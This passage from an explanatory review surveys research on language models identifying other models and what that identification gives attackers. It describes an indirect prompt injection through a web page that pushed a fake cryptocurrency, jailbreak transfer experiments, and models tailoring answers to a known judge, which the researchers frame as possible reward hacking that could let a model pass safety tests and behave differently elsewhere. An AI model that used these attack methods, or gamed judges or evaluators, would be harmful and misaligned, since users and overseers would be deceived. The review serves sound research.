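Familiarity may not explain the whole gap. According to the dates in the study's appendix, only the two Claude models, the two DeepSeek models and OpenAI's o4-mini had cut-offs late enough to cover any of the targets. DeepSeek and Claude were also the best families at identifying others. The only targets these models' training could have covered were Mistral, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini and perhaps Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the general tendency to guess GPT raises the identification rate for GPT-4o-mini. The 33.8% therefore comes from capable identifiers and a handful of targets, while the 14.9% comes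 from a much broader mixture. A fairer test would use the same identifiers for both figures and equally distinctive targets.

Familiarity probably does matter, though, because a model can hardly recognise a name it has never encountered. A model's training data end before its release, so they contain little about other models released around the same time and may not even include its own name. In one of Bai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" as a candidate on the grounds that OpenAI had not released such a model.

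Models with stronger reasoning were slightly better at identifying other model families, scoring 2% to 6.5% higher on F1 in tests by Choi and colleagues. The researchers suggest that these models may notice subtler patterns or may have more recent knowledge. The two explanations are hard to separate for the GPT models, because o4-mini's training data extend eight months past GPT-4o-mini's.

Choi and colleagues also let models chat casually with their counterpart for up to three exchanges. The identifier could not ask directly who the other system was, but it could choose topics that might give it away. After each exchange, it chose one of six model families or "cannot identify". Most identifiers improved as the conversation went on, but the GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently. The researchers suggest that later replies may have led these models to abandon a correct first guess.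 The reasoning models again did better than other models from the same families.

These results need care because of the way the researchers scored them. They ran 20 conversations for each pair of models and calculated *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k guesses chosen from those 20 is right. If c of the n guesses are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An identifier that was right in 3 conversations out of 20, which is roughly chance, would have a pass@1 of 15% but a pass@10 of 89%. A model that has to settle on one answer gets the first figure.

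A conversation also contains several kinds of clue to a model's identity. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* includes a stricter condition to separate them, in which the questioner must ignore style and self-descriptions and ask at least one question that tests ability, such as a mathematics problem. This would show whether a model can recognise its counterpart's abilities as well as its writing style.

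### Why the guesses favour a few names

Davidson and colleagues conjecture that models claim the best answer as their own because of how they are trained. After a model learns to continue text, further training rewards it for answers people prefer. It might then treat any answer that would earn a high reward as its own. Developers also use large pools of human raters whose tastes probably overlap, which could explain why models from different companies largely agree about which answers are best. The researchers did not test this explanation.

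The models' reasoning in Bai and colleagues' study also suggests that they relied on reputation. Models often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as the top tier and attributed good writing to them. Some predicted that Chinese models would write differently, or treated "mini" and "flash" in a name as signs of shallow work. Their stylistic evidence was sometimes unsound too. GPT-5 once attributed a text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely". Gemini had written the text, and a count by Bai and colleagues found that Gemini used the phrase more than any other model, while Claude seldom used it.

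In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) measured how much self-recognition depends on text quality. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. Models either picked their own text from a pair or judged whether they had written a single text. The researchers compared the results with the models' ratings on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. Accuracy was very high against lower-rated models but below 50% against higher-rated ones. The rating gap explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in each model's accuracy.

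Quality therefore explains only part of the results. The researchers estimated how well each model would do against another with the same rating, and the average was about 60% with two texts and 54% with one. A few models scored well above average with two texts, but only some kept that advantage with one. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 72% to about 62%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 75% to 51%. The single-text figures are the better guide to a conversation, where a model sees the other's writing without its own version to compare.

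This also helps explain why the wider literature is so divided. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) lists several experiments in which models did recognise their own text, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes how those experiments differ from Davidson and colleagues' negative result. Some of the positive experiments compared a model's text with a person's, and some showed the model two texts side by side. St. Amand and colleagues found that accuracy varied with both the format and the kind of text, so the result of one test is a poor guide to the result of another.

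For code, length may explain most of how well models recognise their own work. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar, 2026) tested whether current commercial models could recognise their own solutions to programming problems. When models judged one solution at a time, their *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on their own texts and on others' texts, was between 49% and 58%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. When models compared two solutions, their success closely tracked how often their own solution was the longer one (correlation 0.93). When asked which of two solutions a named model had written, they succeeded for some pairs and consistently chose the wrong solution for others, much as GPT-3.5 did with Opus.

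When Barkhordar removed comments and standardised variable names, ten of the twelve results he retested fell to chance. A trained classifier could still separate most of the pairs, so the code still differed between models, but the models asked to judge it did not use those differences.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the paper, identifying which model wrote it is much harder, because models' writing has become more alike and many companies each offer several versions.

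A model's ability to identify its own family also depends on whether it can tell which family it belongs to. When Bai and colleagues asked the models who they were, all but one named their family correctly every time. The exception was GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which identified itself as Claude in half of its answers. Models name their family less reliably when given a role. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models taking part in group games named their own family in only 35% of answers. When the instructions gave them a false family, they repeated it in 78% of answers and gave their true one in 11%. An operator who renames a model may therefore also change which texts it identifies as its own, though that experiment did not test this.

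### Signals inside the model

A model may process its own text differently and still give the wrong answer when somebody asks who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked at how certain models are about the next word as they read. They measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next piece of text. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one continuation and high when it spreads the probability over many. Five models read answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a version of Llama that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

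When asked, models can also report whether someone else wrote part of their reply. But Asvin G. and Lindsey found that this uses a different internal mechanism from the one that lowers entropy. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also found a strong signal in models' internal activity that separates their own summaries from human ones, although telling a model from a person is easier than telling it from another model.

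At best, a model can use these signals to recognise whether a text is its own, but not to identify which other model wrote it. The signals matter most where several copies of one model interact. They also suggest that a model may have the relevant information even if it answers direct questions poorly.

Training can strengthen this ability. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to recognise their own text, using only about 100 examples for each kind of text. The models generally improved in formats they had not been trained on and, on average, on other kinds of text, though in some cases not on code. The researchers then trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to claim texts by Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B as its own, in effect teaching one model to recognise another. This ability also carried over to other formats. Someone who can fine-tune a model and has samples of another model's writing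 may therefore be able to cheaply train the first to recognise the second. The evidence comes from three fairly small models, so it is uncertain how well this would work with many candidates.

### What web search and tools would add

Web search would mostly fill gaps in a model's knowledge, and it might turn up examples of a newer model's writing. This should help with the worst errors, such as ruling out a real model because its name is unfamiliar. But a lack of candidate names was not the main problem in Bai and colleagues' study, since accuracy stayed at about 10% even when the researchers told the models which ten systems might have written the text. Descriptions on the web may also repeat the reputations that already distort the models' guesses.

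A fingerprinting tool would make more difference, because the model would no longer have to judge the text unaided. An agent that can run code could use LLMmap or AdaptPrint on its counterpart. If it can't put its own questions to the counterpart, it could use a tool that works on any text. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.27% accuracy for such a tool when both the kind of text and the model version differ from those it was trained on.

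The agent's accuracy would then depend mainly on the tool and on how closely the conversation resembles the tool's training data. The near-chance results for unaided models are therefore little reassurance to a defender whose opponent can run code.

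## What an attacker gains from knowing the target model

Identifying the model behind an application helps an attacker only if it makes some attack work better. Pasquini and colleagues describe several ways it could.

The simplest way to use this knowledge is to look up the model's known weaknesses. One example is *glitch tokens*, pieces of text that are in a model's vocabulary but rarely appeared in its training data, and which can make it behave erratically. Model families differ in their vocabularies and training data, so a list of glitch tokens for one model may be useless against another. Other weaknesses come from a type of design, and to exploit them the attacker only needs to know that the model has that design. Pasquini and colleagues cite attacks on *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network.

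Knowing the model's name also lets an attacker practise outside the target application. An attacker who tries hundreds of prompts on a company's application may reach a request limit, and the company may notice. If the application runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same model and use its internal workings to search automatically for inputs that succeed. If the model is proprietary, the attacker can test prompts through the vendor's own interface, which, according to Pasquini and colleagues, typically doesn't limit how many can be sent. The company then sees only the fingerprinting questions and the finished attack. However, the vendor may notice the practice attempts, and an attack that works on the practice model may still fail on the application because the practice model lacks the application's system prompt and filters.

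An attack that succeeds more often also gives the defender fewer failed attempts to notice. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the attacker fails (1 − s)/s times on average before the first success. That is 4 failures at a success rate of 20% and 1.5 at 40%. The difference matters most when an application blocks users after a few suspicious requests.

### A complete attack, demonstrated once

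Pasquini and colleagues identified the model behind their local copy of HuggingChat, which can search the web, and then attacked the application. It ran on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct with a randomly chosen system prompt. After eight questions, the open-set version of LLMmap ranked the right model first. They then used an existing automated tool to build an indirect prompt injection on their own copy of Phi-3-mini, and put it in a simulated web page. When the application retrieved that page during a search, it encouraged the user to invest in a made-up cryptocurrency.

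The demonstration shows that an attacker with no inside information can use a model's replies to identify it and then cause a harmful result. But it covers one application and one small model, and Pasquini and colleagues report no success rate. They also didn't compare the attack with a generic injection, built without knowledge of the model. A generic injection might have worked on Phi-3-mini too, so the demonstration doesn't show how much identifying the model helped. For that comparison, they refer readers to the paper that introduced the injection tool.

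### Telling a jailbreaking model its target's name

Choi and colleagues did compare informed with uninformed attacks, using jailbreaks. They took harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100, and had one model, the jailbreaker, rewrite each request so that a target model would be more likely to answer it. The jailbreaker did this once knowing the target's name and once with the target described only as "Anonymous". The researchers gave both versions to the target, and GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as an appropriate refusal or an inappropriate answer. They then calculated a ratio for each pair of models:

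success ratio = successful jailbreaks with the name / successful jailbreaks without it

A ratio above 1 means that the name helped the attacker. Choi and colleagues found no significant overall gain, which they attribute to the strong safety training of the models they tested. If they are right, the ratio is also unreliable, because when few jailbreaks succeed, a few replies can change it a lot. For example, if two jailbreaks succeed without the name and three succeed with it, the ratio is 1.5.

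The paper's printed example also doesn't show whether knowing the target's name helps, because both jailbreaking models were given it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each rewrote a request about encouraging somebody to gamble their life savings. The target, Llama 3.1, answered Claude's version and refused DeepSeek's, which shows only that Claude was better at the task.

In a separate experiment, Choi and colleagues measured how much more often a judge model preferred a model's answers when that model knew the judge's identity. Models that gained more from knowing the judge also tended to gain more, as jailbreakers, from knowing their target (r = 0.394).

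This is weak evidence. Both measures are averages for each model, and the paper lists 11 models, so the correlation rests on 11 data points at most. Differences in one measure account for about 16% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). With 11 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with no relationship. A correlation of this size would need about 26 models to reach the conventional threshold for significance. Even a significant correlation wouldn't show that skill at pleasing judges helps with jailbreaks, since a more capable model might be better at both.

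The study also tested only a mild form of tailoring. The jailbreaker could use only what it had learned about the target in training, and for many pairs that training ended before the target was released. It wrote its request without practising on the target or revising after a refusal. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who uses the name to get access to the model itself.

### How well attacks work on the wrong model

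Identifying the target model helps an attacker who has a copy of it a lot if attacks built on one model rarely work on others. In that case, a wrong identification wastes the attack. If attacks transfer well, the attacker can build one on any convenient model without identifying the target.

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success both on the model used to build an attack and on other models. It started with the same set of jailbreak prompts throughout and improved them with an automated search. One experiment ran the search separately on each open-weight target. Another ran it only on Qwen2.5-14B and tried the resulting prompts unchanged on the other models. One variant of the search looked for the strongest attacks, and the other looked for attacks near the point where a small change alters whether the model refuses. The strongest attacks did better on the model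 used to build them, but the attacks near that point transferred better to every target.

The table below shows success rates for the better variant for each purpose, since an attacker would choose that one. The rates are in per cent and cover the six open-weight models with results from both experiments in the paper's main comparison.

| Target | Starting prompts | Attack built on Qwen2.5-14B | Attack built on the target |
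|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4 | 48.3 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7 | 51.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1 | 53.1 | 50.1 |
| Yi-6B | 33.8 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4 | 68.5 | 71.6 |
| Average | 24.9 | 56.4 | 61.0 |

Running the search on an unrelated or loosely related model raised the average success rate by about 31 percentage points, and running it on the target model added fewer than 5 more. Using the target model gave a 13-point advantage for Llama, but for Mistral the attack built on a different model did slightly better. For most of these targets, an attacker would therefore gain little from knowing the model.

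Wu and colleagues use different measures in the last two columns, an attack success rate and a transfer success rate. If the transfer rate leaves out attacks that failed on Qwen2.5-14B, the advantage of building attacks on the target model is probably larger than the columns show.

Sharing a family with the source model did not by itself make a target much more vulnerable. Attacks built on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded about as often on Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-9B as on Qwen2.5-7B. Knowing only the target's family may therefore help an attacker less than expected.

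Attacks transferred less well to commercial models. With the better variant, attacks built on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 25.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 35.6% on GPT-4.1 and 43.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates leave more room for a tailored attack to improve, but the attacker can't download these models and would have to test attacks through the vendors' interfaces. Filters that the vendors run around the models could also explain the low rates, and knowing the model's name would do little to get past them. Wu and colleagues did not separate the possible causes. All three models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

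### What predicts transfer

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines why jailbreaks developed on one model can fail on another. The researchers compared the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. They removed parts of a prompt one at a time and measured how the model's prediction changed, to estimate how much each part influenced the model's interpretation of the user's intent.

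In Lin and colleagues' worked example, an automated method had added a string of text to a harmful request. The added text accounted for 63% of the total influence on the smaller model, which was used to build the attack. On the larger model it accounted for only 35%, and the harmful words regained much of their influence. Swapping the two halves of the added text reduced its influence on the smaller model to 40%. The researchers conclude that such attacks *overfit* the source model, meaning they depend on details of its weights that other models don't share. If so, an attack may fail even on a closely related model. But the example uses two models from 2023, and Wu and colleagues' results show that some attacks transfer to other models much better.

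*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The researchers defined a prompt's *strength* on a model as the average of the ten scores, and counted the prompt as successful if the highest score was at least 0.5.

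They also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. A language model turns each prompt into lists of numbers as it reads, much as LLMmap's embedding model does. The researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in that model's representation. If G_A is the set of neighbouring pairs in model A, and G_B the set in model B, then

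similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

The measure is the number of prompt pairs that are neighbours in both models divided by the number that are neighbours in either. It is 1 if both models group the prompts identically and 0 if they share no neighbouring pairs. It works for models of different sizes because it compares only the groupings.

The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). Angell and colleagues measured this as the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. Strength was never a poor predictor between highly similar models, and it also worked well for some dissimilar pairs. The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion weights. These results show how predictable transfer is, not how often it happens.

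A further experiment gives better evidence that similarity causes transfer. For three pairs of models, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate the other's replies to 52,000 harmless requests, using none of its replies to harmful ones. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model succeeded more often on the target in all three pairs. This held for both known jailbreaks and new ones built on the imitating model.

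An attacker could therefore make a useful stand-in for a model without ever learning its name. Hiding the name still makes this harder, because an application's operator might well notice 52,000 requests from one customer. An attacker who knows the model can instead collect its replies directly from the vendor or from a downloaded copy. Fewer requests may be enough, though, since most of the increase in similarity came early in training.

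Wu and colleagues doubt that an attack's strength on the source model is enough to predict transfer, because their strongest attacks transferred less well than the other kind. This may be compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding. Angell and colleagues' main comparison used a fixed collection of prompts, many of which probably exploit weaknesses that models share. Wu and colleagues' strongest attacks came from a search on one model, so some of their strength may be due to the overfitting that Lin and colleagues describe. Neither study tested this explanation.

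### Knowing the parent of a fine-tuned model

Many companies fine-tune a published model on their own data and keep the result private. An attacker can't download that version, but may be able to identify and download the published parent model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Zhe and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They fine-tuned each of eight published models in five ways, using general instructions, mathematics problems or programming tasks. The simulated attacker knew the parent but had no contact with the fine-tuned model while building the attack. The main test used 100 harmful requests.

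The fairest comparison uses a single attack method, GCG, which automatically searches for text to add to a request. On average across the eight parents, GCG succeeded about 50% of the time with full access to the fine-tuned model, about 22% when the attack was built on the parent, and about 13% when it used other models with no knowledge of the parent. Knowing the parent therefore raised GCG's success rate by about 9 percentage points, but to less than half the rate with full access.

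The benefit was also uneven. Knowing the parent helped for six of the eight, including Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised the success rate from 3% to 30%. For the smaller Llama 2 model, the attack built without this knowledge succeeded more often, 40% of the time compared with 24%.

Tan and colleagues then designed a method for an attacker who knows the parent. It uses several fine-tuned versions of the parent to learn which attacks are likely to survive fine-tuning. Its success rate averaged about 76% across the eight parents, ranging from 63% to 89%, and was higher than GCG's with full access for every parent. The best of the four methods that didn't use the parent's identity succeeded between 11% and 40% of the time, depending on the parent. Some of this difference comes from a better method rather than from knowing the parent. But the method requires the parent, so an attacker who fails to identify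 it loses that improvement too.

Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because fine-tuning leaves much of the parent's internal representation in place. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the parent's representation of a jailbreak, whether it would also work on a fine-tuned version that wasn't used to train the classifiers. For models derived from Llama 2, predictions from the deeper layers were right about 75% of the time or more. The researchers made all the fine-tuned models in the main comparison themselves, using five datasets, none of which was meant to strengthen refusals. A model might inherit fewer of the parent's weaknesses if a company adds its own safety training.

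An attacker who mistakes a fine-tuned model for its parent may lose some of the benefit of knowing the target, but would still have a useful starting point for an attack.

### When a tailored attack is worth trying

An attacker who isn't sure of the model has to choose between an attack tailored to the most likely candidate and a generic one. Suppose that the tailored attack succeeds 40% of the time on the right model and 10% of the time on a wrong one, while the generic attack succeeds 20% of the time on any model. These numbers are only illustrative. If p is the probability that the identification is correct, the tailored attack succeeds with probability

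P(success) = 0.4p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.3p

The tailored attack would succeed more than 20% of the time only if p, the probability that the attacker has identified the model correctly, is above one third. If p is 80.6%, AdaptPrint's accuracy in its developers' test, the attack would succeed about 34% of the time. If p is 10.3%, which is within the range that Bai and colleagues found for unaided models, it would succeed about 13% of the time, so the attacker would do better to ignore the identification. An operator who chooses the model at random for each request lowers p, which can remove the benefit of tailoring even if the models' weaknesses remain.

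More generally, let t be the tailored attack's success rate on the right model, w its success rate on a wrong one and g the generic attack's success rate. If g lies between w and t, tailoring pays when

p > (g − w) / (t − w)

In this formula, w depends on how well attacks transfer between models. If they hardly transfer and w is 2%, the attacker must identify the model correctly more than 47% of the time for the tailored attack to beat the generic one, but a correct identification raises the chance of success by 38 points compared with a wrong one. If attacks transfer well and w is 35%, the tailored attack beats the generic one even on the wrong model, and correct identification adds only 5 points. Wu and colleagues' averages, 61.0% on the right model and 56.4% on a wrong one, resemble this second case. Identification could be much more valuable where transfer is poor, as it may be for commercial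 models, but none of these studies measured both t and w for the same commercial target.

The attacker can also choose which attack to use on each target. Suppose a fingerprinting tool gives a confident answer for half of all targets, and 90% of those answers are correct. An attacker who uses the tailored attack on that half and the generic one on the rest would succeed 28.5% of the time overall. A tool that often gives no answer can therefore still be useful if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

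Identifying the model helps an attacker less when more attempts are allowed. With ten independent attempts, the generic attack succeeds at least once 89% of the time, and the tailored attack, with 80.6% identification accuracy, does so 93% of the time. The tailored attack's advantage therefore shrinks from 14 percentage points with one attempt to about 4 with ten. Real attempts on one model aren't independent, so these figures probably overstate how much repetition helps. Even so, an attacker has little reason to identify an application's model unless the application limits attempts.

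## What happens when models in one pipeline recognise each other

An outside attacker has to work out which model an application uses, but the operator of a multi-model pipeline often reveals this to the models in it. Suppose an insurer uses one model to write a reply to a customer's claim, a second to review the draft and a third to decide whether to send it. The writer's instructions may name the reviewing model. The reviewer may receive the draft labelled with the writer's name or a role such as "junior claims agent". The deciding model then reads the draft and the review together, each under its own label. Even if the operator deletes every name and label, the writer's style remains in the draft.

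If the writer's instructions name the model that will read its draft, the writer can adapt to that reader. A name, a label or a familiar style in the draft can also affect how the other two models judge it. Researchers have mostly studied these effects by supplying the names or labels themselves, so much of the evidence concerns models that were told which model they were dealing with.

### Writing for a known judge

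Choi and colleagues tested the writer's side with 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard. A model answered each question twice. One prompt named the judge model that would evaluate the answer, and the other called the judge "Anonymous". The writer knew in both cases that its answer would face a judge, so the only difference was the name. The judge then picked the better answer or declared a tie, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each pair of writer and judge:

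win-lose ratio = wins for the answer written with the judge's name / wins for the answer written without it

Most ratios were above 1, so knowing the judge generally helped writers. They gained most when Llama was the judge and least when DeepSeek was. As a writer, DeepSeek generally adapted less than the others, and when it knew that it would judge its own answers, its ratio was only 0.63.

The individual ratios are imprecise. With 100 questions and no ties, a judge with no preference would produce a ratio between about 0.67 and 1.5 in 95% of cases. DeepSeek's 0.63 is only just outside this range, and in a large grid of pairs a few ratios will fall outside it by chance. The formula in the paper's appendix also divides the informed answer's wins by all the questions it didn't win, so ties count as losses. A judge with no preference that gave 39 wins, 39 losses and 22 ties would produce a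 ratio of 0.64. The same formula would understate the other models' gains. The general tendency towards ratios above 1 is therefore better evidence than any single result.

The paper's examples suggest how some models changed their answers when told which model would judge them. OpenAI's o4-mini preferred fuller answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told that o4-mini would judge its answer about growing wild sugarcane, it added advice on sunlight and spacing, and won. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 wrote shorter answers for o4-mini and lost. But some differences look like chance. Asked for the most interesting fact it knew, a Llama model described mirror neurons when it was told the judge's name and an immortal jellyfish when it wasn't. o4-mini preferred the answer about mirror neurons because it was more detailed, but the topic doesn't seem to have been chosen for o4-mini.

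Choi and colleagues interpret the gains as *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without doing the task any better, but this goes further than the evidence. The judge's instructions listed depth and detail among the qualities to reward, so giving a more detailed answer was partly doing what the test asked. People also write differently for specialists and beginners, which isn't considered cheating.

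One way to tell exploitation from a legitimate fit to the reader is to show the same two answers to other judges, including people. If they also prefer the tailored answer, it is probably better, but if only the named judge prefers it, the writer has exploited that judge's taste. Choi and colleagues didn't make this comparison. They also didn't give the writer the wrong judge's name to test whether any name makes a model write more carefully. Their experiment shows that telling the writer the judge's name can change scores, but not that it makes the scores less accurate.

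Recognition would matter most where a judge model's score is the only check. If a developer trains a model on one judge's scores, the model may learn that judge's preferences along with the task. Choi and colleagues worry especially about safety tests, where a model could satisfy an evaluator it recognises and behave differently elsewhere.

### Writing for a known solver

Answers in their mathematics experiment are either right or wrong, so the scores don't depend on a judge's taste. One model, the sender, restated a problem and explained how to solve it without giving the final answer. Another, the solver, saw only this explanation and returned only an answer. The researchers either told the sender the solver's name or referred to the solver as "another agent". They used 100 problems, four senders and six solvers, and ran the experiment three times.

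Naming the solver generally raised its accuracy, by up to 10% for the weaker solvers, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. The accuracy of stronger solvers such as Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 hardly changed, probably because they could follow either explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations worked about equally well with and without the name. The gains were more noticeable when a model wrote explanations for itself or a closely related model.

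Some of the benefit may come from the explainer doing more of the solver's work. In one example, o4-mini explained a dice problem to Mistral by working it through to 6/216, the unsimplified answer. When it didn't know which model the solver was, it left out the last steps. An operator who only wants correct answers should welcome the extra help, but it would spoil a test of what Mistral can do alone.

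The benefit is still real, and an operator who hides every model's identity may lose it. The sender probably only needs to know how capable the solver is, so a short description of the solver's abilities might work as well as its name, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Whether judges favour their own text

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over other models'. It matters wherever developers replace human graders with models, including in training and safety monitoring. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early work on LLM judges reported this bias in 2023, along with preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognising their own news summaries also tended to favour them more strongly. This suggested that judges favour their own work because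 they recognise it.

However, a judge that favours its own answers may have written better ones. An accurate judge that is much stronger than the model it is compared with would choose its own answer nearly every time. Later studies therefore compare the judge's votes with an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes the *DBG score*, the difference between a judge's scores for its own answers and "gold" judgments that stand in for their true quality. On open-ended questions, the gold judgments came from a panel of three other models, so the score's accuracy depends on how accurately the panel judges quality.

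Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show why the average difference between votes and quality can mislead. Let a be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better. Let v₁ be the probability that it votes for its own answer in those cases, and v₀ the probability that it does so when its answer is worse. Then

bias = (1 − a) × v₀ − a × (1 − v₁)

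The first term is the share of all cases in which the judge votes for itself even though its answer is worse, and the second is the share in which it votes against itself even though its answer is better. Suppose a judge has the better answer 70% of the time, votes for itself in 90% of those cases, and also votes for itself in 40% of the cases where its answer is worse. The first term is then 12 percentage points and the second is 7, so the overall bias is only 5 points. To find out whether a judge favours itself unfairly, we therefore need to look at v₀, the rate at which it votes for itself when its answer is worse.

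Even v₀ can be high without self-preference. A question that was too hard for the judge to answer may also be too hard for it to grade, and a judge that guesses will vote for its own wrong answer half the time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model and measured how often the judge voted for it. Only the amount by which v₀ exceeds this rate counts as self-preference.

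They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets. In 44% of experiments, the judge showed no remaining self-preference or favoured the other model, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The table below shows their results for six sizes of Qwen2.5, in billions of weights, on a set of open-ended questions. The second column gives the average probability, in per cent, that the judge votes for its own worse answer, and the third gives the excess in percentage points.

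| Size of Qwen2.5 | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest models vote almost at random, which makes them look the most biased without the control. The largest models make fewer mistakes as judges, but about half of the 32-billion-weight model's votes for its own worse answers remain after the control. If this pattern holds for other model families, self-preference may be a larger part of the problem in more capable judges. The table covers only one family and one dataset, and all six models are old.

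The excess doesn't prove that the judge recognised its own text, either. A judge that wrote a wrong answer probably treats the false claim in it as true, and would tend to favour any text that makes the same claim. Roytburg and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule this out, because they matched answers by whether they were worse, not by whether they contained the same mistake. A judge may also favour wording that it can easily predict, and *Who Judges Matters* cites work linking self-preference to this. Both explanations fit well with the evidence that unaided models are poor at recognising their own text.

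*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tests for self-preference without writing style as a cue. Ten models chose sets of requirements for a story from a shared list, then judged the sets. Each model's choices followed a distinctive pattern, but self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had chosen each set. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the judges slightly favoured other models' choices over their own.

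The researchers then added labels saying who had made the selections. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had really made them. Someone who controls the labels in a pipeline might therefore be able to raise a draft's score without changing its text.

Forbidding a model from judging its own output may not be enough to prevent biased scores. *Who Judges Matters* studies panels in which no judge scores its own answers, but a judge can score answers from its own model family. It cites earlier findings that judges favour their own family, even after adjustment for quality, and also favour models that behave like them. A judge from another company could therefore still be biased towards a model that behaves similarly.

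### What "self" and "peer" labels do in a debate

In a *multi-agent debate*, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own before a majority vote. The prompt normally labels each earlier answer as the model's own or a peer's. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) examines the effect of these labels.

Their main experiment used five copies of one model. Each copy saw its own previous answer and that of one peer. When the two answers differed, the researchers measured how often the copy switched to the peer's answer (*conformity*) and how often it kept its own (*obstinacy*). Conformity minus obstinacy, Δ, is positive if the copy tends to follow its peer. On professional medicine questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched 80.0% of the time and kept its own answer 19.2% of the time, so Δ was 0.608. Since all five copies were the same model, the peer's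 answer was no more likely to be right than the copy's own.

The researchers describe the revision with a simple model of belief. An agent holds a number α for each possible answer, which represents its confidence in that answer. It gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's α divided by the total. After reading the two earlier answers, it adds a weight w_self to the number for its own answer and w_peer to the number for its peer's. If A is the new total, then

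conformity = (α_peer + w_peer) / A

obstinacy = (α_self + w_self) / A

Δ = [(α_peer − α_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / A

The first difference in Δ reflects what the agent already believed about the two answers. The second reflects how much weight it gives to an answer because of who wrote it. Without the labels, the agent has no way to tell which answer was its own, so the two weights should be equal and the second difference should vanish. The *Identity Bias Coefficient* (IBC) measures the effect of the labels by comparing the two conditions:

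IBC = Δ with labels − Δ without labels = (w_peer − w_self) / A

A positive coefficient means that the labels make the agent defer to its peer, and a negative one means that they make it favour itself. Suppose an agent starts with a confidence of 3 in its own answer, 2 in its peer's and 1 in everything else. Without labels, it adds 2 to both its own answer and its peer's, so it keeps its own 50% of the time and switches to its peer's 40% of the time, and Δ is −0.1. If the labels make it add 1 to its own answer and 3 to its peer's, the percentages swap, so Δ is 0.1 and the IBC is 0.2. The last part of the formula is exact only if the labels shift weight between the two answers without changing the total, as they do here.

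Choi, Zhu and Li tested five models on four sets of questions. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 cases, and both negative ones came from Mistral-7B. Removing the labels reduced Qwen2.5-32B's Δ on the medical questions from 0.608 to 0.024. The average size of Δ across all 20 cases fell from 0.23 to 0.07.

The paper's conclusion that anonymisation eliminates identity bias is a little too strong. Llama-8B's Δ on the medical questions went from 0.151 to −0.157, about as far from zero as before. In three other cases, Δ also moved slightly further from zero. Some of this may be chance, but the remaining gaps could also come from something the labels don't control, such as the order of the answers.

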